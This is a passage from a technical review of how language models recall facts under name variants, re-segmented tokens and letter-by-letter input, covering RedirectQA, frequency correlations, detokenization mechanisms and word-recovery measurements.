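| Occupation | Stan Coveleski: baseball player (right) | Stan Covaleski: actor (wrong) |
| Place of birth | J. M. Coetzee: Cape Town (right) | J M Coetzee: Cape Town (right) |
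| Father | Howard Graham Buffett: Warren Buffett (right) | Howard G. Buffett: Howard Buffett (wrong) |
| Sport | José García Castro: baseball (wrong) | Pepillo II: soccer (right) |
| Occupation | George Clanton: boxer (wrong) | Mirror Kisses: singer (right) |

A pseudonym and a one-letter misspelling both led to "actor". This looks like a default answer for an unfamiliar name, since nothing about a DJ or a baseball player would suggest it. In the Buffett example, the model may have kept some information about the family, because Warren Buffett's father was named Howard. It may also have copied most of the answer from the question.

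The last two rows show the reverse case, where the model answers correctly when given the alias but not the canonical name. Separate routes would easily explain this. If the footballer appears in the training text mostly as "Pepillo II", the model could learn his sport from that name without linking it to "José García Castro". The shared-route hypothesis can also explain it, because the canonical name consists of three very common Spanish names and may not lead the model to this particular person, while the distinctive nickname does. The model might also have guessed, because "Pepillo II" sounds like a footballer and "Mirror Kisses" like a musical act.

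Testing several facts about the same person would help decide between these explanations. If the facts are recalled through a shared route, an alias should work for all of them or for none. RedirectQA is poorly suited to this test because its facts are a random sample from Wikidata, so most entities probably appear with only one fact.

The scoring may also make models look more accurate and more consistent than they are on questions about places in the United States. In the 2025 paper's examples, Pythia-12B says Beesley's Point Bridge, which is in New Jersey, is in Australia, whether or not the question includes the apostrophe. The scorer counts both answers as correct, probably because it accepts "US" in lower case anywhere in the answer, and "Australia" contains "us". The 2026 scoring rule also accepts any answer that contains a valid name and allows changes of case, so it could make the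 same mistake.

### The frequency of the name and of the entity

If an entity's names are coupled, accuracy under one of them should depend partly on how often the training text uses the others.

To test this, Nishida and colleagues ran an entity linker over the training text of Pythia and OpenSciRef and a 10% sample of OLMo 2's. An entity linker is a program that matches passages of text to Wikipedia entities. *Entity frequency* is how often the linker found the entity under any name, and *surface frequency* is how often it found the entity under the exact name used in the question. If the text mentions *The New York Times* 1,000 times, 300 of them as "NYT", the entity frequency is 1,000 and the surface frequency of "NYT" is 300.

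They excluded names that the linker never found. This left 4,284 of the dataset's 30,560 name-fact pairs (14%) for Pythia and OpenSciRef.

Both frequencies correlate with accuracy. For Pythia-12B under canonical names, the correlation is 0.244 for entity frequency and 0.197 for surface frequency. But the two frequencies also tend to rise together, so either could owe its correlation to the other. A *partial correlation* removes this overlap. To control for surface frequency, one first predicts accuracy from surface frequency with a straight line, then predicts entity frequency from surface frequency in the same way. The partial correlation is the correlation between what the two predictions leave unexplained. Writing A for accuracy, and E and S for the logarithms of entity and surface frequency, it is

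$$\rho(E,A\mid S)=\frac{\rho_{EA}-\rho_{ES}\,\rho_{SA}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ES}^2)(1-\rho_{SA}^2)}}$$

| Model | Names | Entity frequency, controlling for surface frequency | Surface frequency, controlling for entity frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | canonical | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | variants | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | canonical | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | variants | 0.065 | 0.114 |

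For canonical names, surface frequency does almost nothing to help predict recall once entity frequency is known. This is partly because most mentions of an entity use its canonical name, so the two counts are nearly interchangeable. Putting Pythia-12B's published values into the formula gives a correlation between the two frequencies of about 0.83 for canonical names but only about 0.46 for variants, so variants are a better test of whether surface frequency has a separate effect.

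When a question uses a variant of an entity's name, both the entity's frequency and the frequency of that particular name matter. Entity frequency has the stronger association in Pythia-12B, and name frequency has the stronger one in OLMo 2 32B. The value for entity frequency falls from 0.125 in the 1B model to 0.065 in the 32B model in the OLMo 2 family, but rises from 0.091 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.146 in the largest, so the difference doesn't reflect a general effect of size. The value is positive and statistically significant in all ten models with public training text, which is evidence that the names are not completely independent.

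Very rare variants might have distorted the results, so Nishida and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the variants that the linker found more than ten times. Entity frequency remained significant in every model, with values of 0.165 for Pythia-12B and 0.071 for OLMo 2 32B. The value for surface frequency fell to 0.053 in Pythia-12B and was no longer significant, but it stayed at 0.100 in OLMo 2 32B.

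All of these correlations are small. A partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy that remains after controlling for the other frequency. Accuracy also depends on many things that neither frequency measures, such as how easy the answer is to guess, and the score for each name and fact can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the 2% figure doesn't measure what share of their facts the names have in common.

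A larger correlation wouldn't prove that two names lead to the same internal representation either. A biography may open with a footballer's full name, mention his birthplace, and then use his nickname. The model could learn the birthplace separately for each name from this one passage. More biographies of him would then improve recall under both names even without a shared representation. The linker also misses some mentions, so entity frequency may partly reflect uncounted uses of the variant itself.

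### Asking whether two names belong to the same entity

Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names match, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair they made two false ones, one by replacing a random character in a name and the other by substituting a similar entity.

The model accepted 33.4% of the true pairs and rejected 71.1% of the false ones. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of these two rates, was 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. It accepted 38.6% of true pairs for aliases and abbreviations, 30.5% for spelling variants and 21.2% for typical errors. The order was quite different on the factual questions, where spelling variants did best. Initialisms and long names had similar balanced accuracy here, although long names did much better on the factual questions.

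A model may therefore recall the same fact under two names without being able to confirm that the names match. This is weak evidence against a shared route, because a yes-or-no question also tests whether a base model understands words such as "initialism". Some of the false pairs may also be faulty. When the question is whether one name is a misspelling of another, changing a random letter can produce another misspelling, so "yes" would still be correct.

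### Ambiguous and rare names

When a model answers wrongly under an alias, it may have answered correctly about someone else with that name. To reduce this problem, Nishida and colleagues removed facts whose canonical name belonged to several Wikidata entities, along with variants that matched the main English name of any entity there. But 977 variants come from the surname category and 395 from the given-name category, and these can be ambiguous without exactly matching an entity's main name. Wikipedia's redirect guideline lists "less specific forms of names" among the reasons for creating a redirect. In the first release of RedirectQA, one question asks what sport "Englmaier" plays, and the expected answer is judo, for Tobias Englmaier. A person would need more context to know which Englmaier was meant.

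Other aliases are so obscure that the training text may never connect them to the entity. Pythia-12B correctly gives London as the birthplace of the writer Theodore Hook, but answers "New York" for Alfred Allendale, one of his pen names. If the training text never connects the two names, the model has no way to link them, and the error is not evidence about whether familiar aliases use the same internal mechanism for recall. The frequency analysis addresses rare names, but the consistency results include every variant, including rare ones. Repeating the consistency test with only common, unambiguous aliases would give a better estimate of how much a change of name itself disrupts recall.

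### Clues in the name

A model can also answer correctly without knowing anything about the particular entity. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What's in a Name?* using drug names, whose endings often indicate the type of drug. They attached real endings to invented stems to make names such as "dimicillin", and found that models often described these fictitious drugs as real drugs of the type their endings indicated.

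They then measured how much the ending contributes to answers about 653 real drugs. For ampicillin, they compared four kinds of name:

- the real name, "ampicillin"
- an invented stem with the real ending, as in "dimicillin"
- the real stem with an invented ending
- an invented stem with an invented ending, as in "dimiglimto"

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct definition in a multiple-choice question, with R for a real part of the name and N for an invented one, stem first. The share of the signal that comes from the ending alone is

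$$\text{affix score}=\frac{p_{NR}-p_{NN}}{p_{RR}-p_{NN}}$$

averaged over ten sets of invented parts. If the model gave the definition a probability of 0.9 for "ampicillin", 0.8 for "dimicillin" and 0.2 for "dimiglimto", the score would be 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Most of what the model appeared to know about ampicillin would then come from "-cillin".

To identify a drug's class, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the ending of the name for 120 of the 653 drugs and on the whole name for 115. For another 384, its response to the real name was not reliably different from its response to an invented one. Accuracy was nearly the same in the first two groups, at 86.6% and 88.2%, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model relied on the ending or the whole name. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) adds that the model relied more on the ending for drugs that were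 rarer in its training text.

The names in RedirectQA contain similar clues. Its first release asks which country the "1995–96 Cupa României" belongs to, then asks again with a hyphen in place of the dash. A model can answer "Romania" both times without knowing anything about that football season. Another question asks what sport "French football Division 1 1959-60" plays, although the canonical name doesn't contain "football". Small spelling changes usually leave such clues in place, while pseudonyms and initialisms often remove them. This could explain part of the advantage of spelling variants.

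Invented names that contain the same clues would make a useful control. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026), a study of text annotation, pairs each of 995 public figures with up to four invented names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differs by a single edit, and an unrelated name matched for region and gender. When a text gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna assigned the public figure's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often under the famous name than under the unrelated one. The control shows how often the model would choose that occupation without recognizing the person. RedirectQA has no comparable names, so it can't separate recall from inference in this way.

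### Letters and tokens change together

When Pythia-12B fails on "Stan Covaleski", the cause could be the wrong letter, the unfamiliar tokens or both. Still, in the 2025 experiment, the model kept 84.2% of its correct answers when names were spelled differently. Even if clues in the names account for some of these, changing the tokens evidently doesn't always prevent recall.

A fairer comparison would pair each misspelling with the correctly spelled name, split into about as many tokens. If both caused the same loss of accuracy, the change in tokens would be enough to explain it. Any extra loss under the misspelling would probably come from the changed letters. This method wouldn't work for the alias "Jack Back", because no way of splitting "David Guetta" resembles it.

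## How a word split into pieces is put back together

Detokenization combines the pieces of a word into one representation. The token erasure that Feucht and colleagues found is only indirect evidence of it. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, gave the first full account of how it works. On their account, attention in the first layers gathers information from the earlier pieces at the last one, and the MLPs then retrieve a vector for the whole word from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced both steps to particular components but dispute that the second is retrieval.

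### Recovering the word from its last piece

Kaplan and colleagues mainly studied Llama-2-7B. They took words from a set of Wikipedia articles, choosing those with more than three letters that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, and split each at random into two to five tokens. For example, "cats" might become `ca` and `ts`. They then gave the model the 100 tokens that came before the word in the article, followed by the pieces.

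At every layer, they compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. If the closest vector belonged to `cats`, they counted the word as recovered. This is a variant of the *logit lens*, a method that normally uses a model's output vectors to show which token it is about to predict. The recovery rate climbed after the fourth layer, peaked above 80% at layer 15 of 32 and then declined, possibly because the upper layers shift to predicting the next token.

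Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test with typos, made by swapping two letters, deleting one or inserting one, and checked whether the vector for the last piece came to resemble the one for the correctly spelled word. A third test used words that the tokenizer always splits. These have no vocabulary vector to compare with, so the researchers used *Patchscopes*, a technique that prompts the model to express its internal state in words. They replaced X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" with the vector from the last piece, and counted a success if the model wrote the original word.

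| Input to Llama-2-7B | Test | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-token words, split at random | nearest vocabulary vector | over 80% | 93.2% |
| The same kind of words with typos | nearest vocabulary vector | about 40% | 66% |
| Words that always have several tokens | repeating the word | 64% | 77.4% |

The first two rows come close to separating the effect of changed letters from that of changed tokens, which RedirectQA couldn't do. Both sets of words were split into two to five pieces, but the model recovered far fewer of the misspelled ones, so the wrong letters probably make words harder to recover, apart from any effect of the splitting. The comparison is rough because Kaplan and colleagues didn't match each typo with a split into the same number of tokens.

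In the third test, the model could not repeat 22.6% of the words, whichever layer the vector came from. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the inner lexicon. Alternatively, the model may represent some of them in a form that doesn't work as an input. The method's success rate depended heavily on the type of text. It recovered 72.9% of the multi-token words it tried from Wikipedia, 58.3% from biomedical abstracts and 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia.

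Another experiment suggests that models have trouble reassembling rare words. Kaplan and colleagues shuffled the pieces of 10,000 real words to make nonsense words, then classified each item by the four most similar vectors in a training set. At layer 13, the vector at the last piece distinguished words from nonsense with 89% accuracy. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy was only 61%, so the model seems to register the word only once it is complete. The classifier mistook "Unitarianism" for nonsense and "nonwith" for a word. Many people and places in factual benchmarks have names much rarer than "Unitarianism".

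The vector at the last piece also contains more than a blend of the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues added about 10,000 multi-token words to the vocabulary, gave each an input and an output vector derived from the vector at its last piece, and briefly trained the new vectors. The model then predicted the next token of Wikipedia text with 51.9% accuracy, close to its original 52.2%. When they started from the average of the pieces' vectors instead, accuracy was 47.3%.

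### Attention between the pieces

In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended to the first more strongly in layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero) than a single-token word attends to the token before it, and less strongly in layers 3 to 17. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model gets the information it uses from the first token early and makes little use of that token afterward.

Part of this pattern is visible in a model's weights before it processes any text. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, broke down the attention scores in the first layer of GPT-2 into six terms. One of them depends almost entirely on which two tokens are involved:

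$$T_{ij}=\frac{e_i\,W\,e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the vocabulary vector of the current token, e<sub>j</sub> is the vocabulary vector of an earlier token, W is a weight matrix from one attention head, and the σ's scale the vectors to a standard size. For the token `tarian`, the earlier token with the highest score in one head is `Liber`, which completes "Libertarian". For `_Jackson`, the three highest-scoring earlier tokens in another head are `_Peter`, `_Jesse` and `_Michael`. Other terms depend on position and favour nearby tokens.

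The `_Jackson` example illustrates what a name could lose through re-segmentation, though Kamoda and colleagues didn't test this. The first-layer preference for "Michael" belongs to the token `_Jackson`. If the surname were split into `_Jack` and `son`, the last piece would be a token that also ends "Johnson" and "Wilson", so it would not be expected to favor "Michael" in that layer. The model would first have to assemble the surname and then connect it to the first name in a later layer.

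### The feed-forward layers and the capitals of split countries

Kaplan and colleagues applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs for words with typos to find out what the MLPs contribute. In 70% of cases, the output of at least one layer matched the intended word, usually a few layers before the residual stream did. They then split words such as "eating" into `eat` and `ing` and set to zero only the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

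A further experiment tested factual recall with the prompt "The capital of [country] is", using countries whose names are normally a single token.

| Country name in the prompt | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Whole | 95% |
| Split into two tokens | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, MLP outputs that match the country removed | 41% |

At least one published test, though a small one, re-segments only the name in a factual question. Splitting the name lowered the score by seven points, a smaller drop than on many benchmarks that re-segment the whole question, but the test used countries with single-token names, which are among the most familiar entities in a model's training data.

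The last row supports the view that the model recalls facts about split and unsplit names by a shared route. Recall from the split name depended heavily on the MLP outputs that resembled the country's ordinary, unsplit token. If the model had reached the capital directly from the pieces, removing those outputs should have done no more harm than removing random ones. The random control is imperfect because the outputs that match the country may come mostly from early layers, where recall depends on the MLPs anyway, while random removal also affects layers that matter less. Removing outputs for an unrelated word at the same layers would have been a stricter test.

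### Canonicity

Busigin and Pinter also split words that normally have one token, but they compare each split word with the internal state that the same word produces when it is whole. They call the result *canonicity*. For a word w and a split s, in a model with n layers,

$$\text{canonicity}(s,w)=\cos\!\left(x^{\,n-2}_{\text{last}}(s),\;x^{\,n-2}(w)\right)$$

where x<sup>n−2</sup> is the residual stream after the second-to-last layer and "last" means the last piece. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Llama-2-7B, the comparison takes place at layer 30.

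Canonicity is closely linked to what the model predicts next. Busigin and Pinter ranked the splits by canonicity and divided them into fifths. The model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases in the top fifth and 24% in the bottom fifth. This is partly because they measured canonicity close to the output, where the residual stream mainly reflects the coming prediction, so similar vectors should give similar predictions. Facts become available at the final name token in much earlier layers, and high canonicity near the output doesn't show that the split and whole words already had similar vectors there.

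The same word can succeed or fail depending on where the cut falls. After `_ad`, `vanced`, Llama-2-7B predicts much the same continuations as after "advanced", including "technology". After `_advance`, `d`, it predicts `raft` and `iet`, as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter give more examples, which they chose from the words with the largest difference between their best and worst splits:

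| Word | Good split | Canonicity | Bad split | Canonicity | Top prediction after the bad split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | `_sh`, `own` | 0.96 | `_show`, `n` | 0.29 | `ights` |
| median | `_med`, `ian` | 0.92 | `_media`, `n` | 0.26 | `ation` |
| gender | `_g`, `ender` | 0.98 | `_ge`, `nder` | 0.36 | `8` |
| cried | `_c`, `ried` | 0.92 | `_cr`, `ied` | 0.29 | `ie` |

Surprisingly, some of the bad splits divide a word into its meaningful parts, such as "advance" plus "d" and "show" plus "n". Such splits aren't harmful in themselves, since Kaplan and colleagues recovered 85% of words like "eating" from `eat` and `ing`. A single final letter may be the greater problem, because it gives so little information about the word. It can't be the only problem, though, because "gender" also fails and its last piece has four letters.

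The canonical tokenization of "Hawaii", `_Hawai` and `i`, also ends in a single letter, but the model could learn that sequence throughout its training. When a person's name is re-segmented, the model may still recall facts about them with one cut but not with another. The random re-segmentation scores of Zheng and colleagues average over both kinds of cut.

### What attention and the MLP each contribute

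To separate the two steps, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words that share one piece, with one split in each pair high in canonicity and the other low.

- "Poor" and "error" share their second piece: `_po`, `or` succeeds (0.91) and `_err`, `or` fails (0.48).
- "Folder" and "food" share their first piece, `fo`. The split of "folder" succeeds (0.94) and that of "food" fails (0.51).

In the first pair, the vector at the second position starts out identical in both words, so any later difference must come from the first piece through attention. The words in the second pair share their first piece and differ only in the second. For Llama-2-7B, there were more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

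They then used activation patching. They copied one component's output at the second position from the successful word into the run with the failed word, let the model continue, and measured how similar the result was to the successful word in its whole form. If c is this similarity, the share of the gap that the patch closes is

$$\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}}-c_{\text{failed}}}$$

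When the first pieces differed, copying the attention output of layer 1 raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful split reached 0.91, so this closed 53% of the gap. A single attention output from "poor" therefore moves the model more than halfway from `_err`, `or` to a representation of "poor". Patching any component before layer 1 had no effect, and patching any one MLP layer closed at most 28% of the gap.

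When the second pieces differed, copying the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. So attention carries information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

After the attention patch, the model's top prediction matched that of the successful word in 27.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% before the patch and 3.9% when the patch came from an unrelated word. In ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Layer 1 attention is therefore much more important for joining pieces of a word than for joining separate words, although a full name such as "Michael Jordan" may be an intermediate case that these comparisons don't cover.

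Three attention heads in layer 1 account for most of attention's effect, together closing 39% of the gap. Their output points only slightly in the direction of the whole word's vocabulary vector (average cosine 0.053). Busigin and Pinter describe it as a nudge, specific to the first piece, that the MLP uses to build the word.

### Longer words and other models

A word split into more pieces takes more layers to put back together. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time, to find the first layer where it contained enough to close 80% of the gap. In Llama-2-7B, this was layer 2 for words split into two pieces and layer 6 for words split into six. The third piece added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one.

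Longer words need few extra layers because the middle pieces pass information along. Replacing a middle piece's internal state in a successfully reassembled word with its state from the failed word makes the representation at the last piece worse, even though the middle piece is the same token in both. Each middle position matters for only two or three layers, and these layers are about one layer deeper for each successive position. Replacing all the middle states at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In the longer words, this loss was greater than the sum of the losses from replacing each state separately, so the other middle pieces partly compensate when only one is disrupted.

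All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested went through the same two steps, but at different speeds. The speed varied with the model's *positional encoding*, the method by which it represents the order of its tokens. Older models such as GPT-2 learn a vector for each absolute position, for example the fifth, and add it to the input. Rotary encoding, which Llama 2 and Gemma 2 use, rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that their match depends on the distance between tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance.

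| Positional encoding | Models | Layer that closes 80% of the gap, two pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1 to 3 | 5 to 6 |
| ALiBi | 1 (BLOOM-7B1) | 5 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5 to 10 | 11 to 17 |

The models didn't split this way by size, depth, tokenizer or training data. Busigin and Pinter suspect that a model with absolute positions must first identify the preceding token, though they say this is untested. The explanation is slightly at odds with Kamoda and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 already favours close and related tokens in its first layer. Both can be true if GPT-2 starts joining the pieces in that layer but finishes much later.

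This timing matters for recalling facts because Pythia 2.8B turns a first name and surname into a representation of the person in MLP layers 2 to 6, according to Google DeepMind's study of athletes. Busigin and Pinter tested three Pythia models of other sizes, and in those a word in three pieces reached the 80% mark only at layer 5. If Pythia 2.8B behaves the same way, a surname split into three pieces would be ready only when the lookup was almost over. The model might fail to recall the fact even though it had put the name together correctly, and measuring canonicity near the end of the model wouldn't reveal this.

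### Predicting failure from the early layers

If the process is mostly over after a few layers, its outcome should be visible there. Busigin and Pinter took the residual stream of Llama-2-7B in layer 2 at the last piece of each split. They averaged it over the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and over the fifth with the lowest, then subtracted one average from the other. A new split's score is how far its vector extends in the direction of this difference.

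The probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with chance at 0.5. The probe reached 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction learned from isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 in isolation and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context.

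Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart, so these scores come from an easier task than a real application would involve. The probe could still help researchers study factual errors. If a re-segmented name scores badly in layer 2 and the model then gives a wrong answer, the failure probably began with the name. Nobody appears to have combined the probe with a test of factual recall.

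### Stored words or continuous composition

Kaplan and colleagues interpret their results as retrieval, in which the MLPs hold a lexicon, the collected pieces work like a search key, and the layers return the word. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP instead composes the word by a continuous transformation. Their main evidence comes from multiplying the MLP output of layer 1 by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, the normal output, then declined. They conclude that the absence of a threshold or step rules out retrieval of discrete entries.

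The conclusion doesn't follow, because scaling the output would also produce a smooth curve if the MLP were doing a lookup. If it looked up a stored vector for "folder" and added it to the residual stream, half of that vector would move the residual stream part of the way towards "folder", and the full vector would move it further. Detecting a lookup would require varying the *input*, for example by blending the attention signals from `_po` and `_err` in different proportions before they reach the MLP. If the MLP retrieves stored vectors, the output should switch fairly abruptly from "error" to "poor", whereas continuous composition should produce a gradual change.

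The two positions are also closer than they first appear. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that it combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer, unlike a dictionary with one entry per key. The remaining dispute is whether the model can only assemble words it has effectively stored or can also build a usable representation for new combinations.

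Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, found that models may differ in how they put a split word back together. They used 3,432 English words that six models could represent either whole or as two pieces. They fed each piece to the model separately, added the two resulting vectors, and applied one rotation fitted for all words. They then tested whether the closest whole-word vector was that of the original word.

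This simple addition worked well at every layer in Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, and until the later layers in Falcon and Qwen2.5. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it worked only moderately at the input and failed almost immediately after it. But when the pieces entered the model together, addition also worked in the middle layers of the Llama models. Peng and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of memorization. The need for attention to carry information from one piece to the next could also explain it, since pieces fed in separately cannot interact.

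Addition worked less well for root words such as "dog" than for words with meaningful parts such as "prepared". Names are more like root words, because nothing about `Cov` or `eles` indicates a baseball player. A model could perhaps compose the spelling of any surname from its pieces, but it can only get facts about the person from what it has stored.

### Why most names are missing from the evidence

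Canonicity can be measured only for words that exist as a single token, because the split word is compared with the whole one. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that this excludes most proper names, rare words and technical terms, and that their method can't show whether the same two steps apply to them. They also converted every word to lower case before checking whether it was a single token, so even a capitalised name that has its own token, as many country names do, was tested in lower case or not at all.

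They also name the limit that canonicity treats the state produced by the whole word as the only correct result. If a split word led to the right facts by a separate route, through a different internal state, it would count as a failure. The 24% of cases in the lowest fifth where the top prediction still matched may include some of these, although two different internal states can also produce the same easy next token by chance.

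In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to follow how models assemble words in several languages. The tokenizer always splits the name "Layla", for example, into `L`, `ay` and `la`. At the second piece, the model could produce "Lay" from the first layer, and at the last piece it could produce "Layla" from the fifth. Prefixes typically merged gradually like this across the languages they examined, and Mehta and colleagues conclude that the inner lexicon is compositional, with parts of words as intermediate steps. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* reports a related early-layer process for words that arrive as single characters.

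But being able to repeat "Layla" is a long way from knowing which Layla the text is about.

Researchers could avoid the single-token requirement by changing what they compare against. For "Hawaii", they could use the hidden state at the end of the canonical tokens `_Hawai`, `i` instead of the whole-word state, and measure how close each re-segmentation comes to it in the layers where the model retrieves facts. The same measurement would work for full names, with other people's names as a control.

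## Text spelled out letter by letter

A prompt split into single letters contains none of the word tokens from which a model normally recalls facts. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether a model's layers rebuild these tokens. They found many of these tokens in the residual stream, and accuracy fell when they disrupted the rebuilding.

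But the measure of recovery doesn't predict which model families lose the least accuracy on spelled-out text. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 2.3 percentage points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, although the method detected little more than half of its canonical tokens.

### How the recovery score works

At every letter and every layer, Yang and colleagues compare the residual stream with the model's input embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. They keep the five highest-scoring tokens. A canonical token counts as recovered if it appears in any of these lists, so the score for layer ℓ is

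$$R^{\ell}=\frac{\text{canonical tokens found in at least one list at layer }\ell}{\text{all canonical tokens in the text}}$$

Suppose the text is "Paris is in France", with the canonical tokens `Paris`, `_is`, `_in` and `_France`. The lists below are invented and have two tokens each instead of five. The lists at the other letters contain none of the four canonical tokens.

| Position | Highest-scoring tokens |
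|---|---|
| "s" of "Paris" | `Paris`, `aris` |
| "s" of "is" | `_is`, `s` |
| "n" of "in" | `_France`, `n` |
| "e" of "France" | `ance`, `e` |

Three of the four canonical tokens appear somewhere, so the score is 0.75. But `_France` appears only at the end of "in", before any letter of "France", so the model may just be predicting the next word. If a token counts only when it appears at one of its own letters, the score drops to 0.5.

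Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements with this stricter rule. The scores fell only slightly, and the order of the models and datasets stayed the same. The pattern across layers didn't change either. Gemma-2-9B still reaches its full recovery early, and Llama-3.2-3B still recovers words in two stages. Stray matches elsewhere in the text therefore inflate the score a little but don't explain the main results.

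The stricter rule still leaves some room for guessing. The token `_France` includes the space before the word, so if the model correctly guessed the word at that space, before reading any of its letters, the guess would count as recovery. Counting only matches at the last letter, as Kaplan and colleagues did with the last piece of a split word, would rule this out.

The choice of five tokens matters less, since lists of one to 20 tokens gave similar curves across the layers, although longer lists naturally gave higher scores.

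### Recovery and accuracy in different models

| Model | Recovery score on ARC-Easy | Accuracy lost with character-level input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 35.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 2.3 points |

Llama recovered more of its tokens than Qwen but lost about 15 times as much accuracy. The Llama model is the smallest of the three, but size can't be the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that character-level input also lowered the larger Llama-3.1-8B's score on ARC-Easy by 21.5 points, compared with 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

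Recovery is more informative within a model family. Yang and colleagues report that models with stronger recovery in their early layers also kept more of their accuracy. Recovery rose with size in the Qwen family, and the larger Gemma model had much stronger early recovery than the smaller one. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* also found that larger models were more robust to random re-segmentation. On questions about a supplied passage, the relative loss was 14.6% for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for the 8B model and 10.8% for the 14B model.

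The trend within model families doesn't prove that better recovery causes better answers, since both could improve with size for separate reasons.

Yang and colleagues looked for a design feature that would explain the differences between families. Sliding-window attention, which limits some or all layers to nearby tokens, didn't explain them. Neither did *embedding tying*, in which a model uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. Tying could matter because later states are less likely to stay close to the input vectors in a model with two separate matrices, so a score based on those vectors could underestimate how many words the model has recovered. But recovery in the Qwen family rose with model size whether or not the models tied their embeddings.

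Like canonicity, the score may miss words that a model represents in another form. If Qwen2.5-7B rebuilds "magnet" as a state that doesn't resemble the input vector of `magnet`, the method counts this as a failure. It does so whether the state joins the model's usual computation in a later layer or the model reaches the answer through a separate one.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* tested hidden states without comparing them with input vectors. It used the final hidden state at a sentence's last token to search for the sentence's translation in another language. If different tokenizations lead to similar states, the search should succeed with all of them. Character-level input made the search less accurate in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, with the smallest drop in Qwen and the largest in Gemma. The Qwen and Gemma models are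 newer than those in the recovery study, and a sentence's final state reflects much more than its individual words. Still, the results fit the suggestion that Qwen handles spelled-out text better than its recovery score implies.

A model can also recover the words and then fail to use them. Instruction tuning accounts for much of the robustness that Zheng and colleagues measured, so two models that recover words about equally well could still perform differently if their instruction tuning differs.

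### Removing the recovered word

To test whether the recovered words contribute to the answer, Yang and colleagues removed them from the residual stream:

1. They gave the model a question in single-letter tokens.
2. For a word that the model had recovered, they took the vector w of its canonical token.
3. They subtracted the part of the residual stream h that pointed in the direction of w.
4. They let the remaining layers run and checked the answer.

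The subtraction has the form

$$h' = h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

Accuracy consistently fell. This drop is better evidence than the recovery score alone, because a word could be detectable in the residual stream without affecting the model's behavior.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives an example of such a harmless signal. It trained a probe on Pythia-70M to detect memorized text, then removed the probe's direction at one layer. The signal at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the text, and part of the signal returned two layers later. Removing a direction at a single layer can therefore be too little, because later layers rebuild the signal. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell, so the directions they removed, or others that overlap with them, do affect accuracy.

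How much they matter depends partly on the length of w. The formula removes the word's component exactly only if w has length 1, and as printed it doesn't include that scaling. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* uses the same formula but specifies a vector of unit length. For a vector of length c, the subtraction multiplies the component by 1 − c². Suppose the component has a size of 4:

- If w has length 1, nothing is left.
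- If w has length 0.5, a component of 3 remains, so most of the word is still there.
- If w has length 2, the component becomes −12. The residual stream now points strongly away from the word, which could disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with losing the word.

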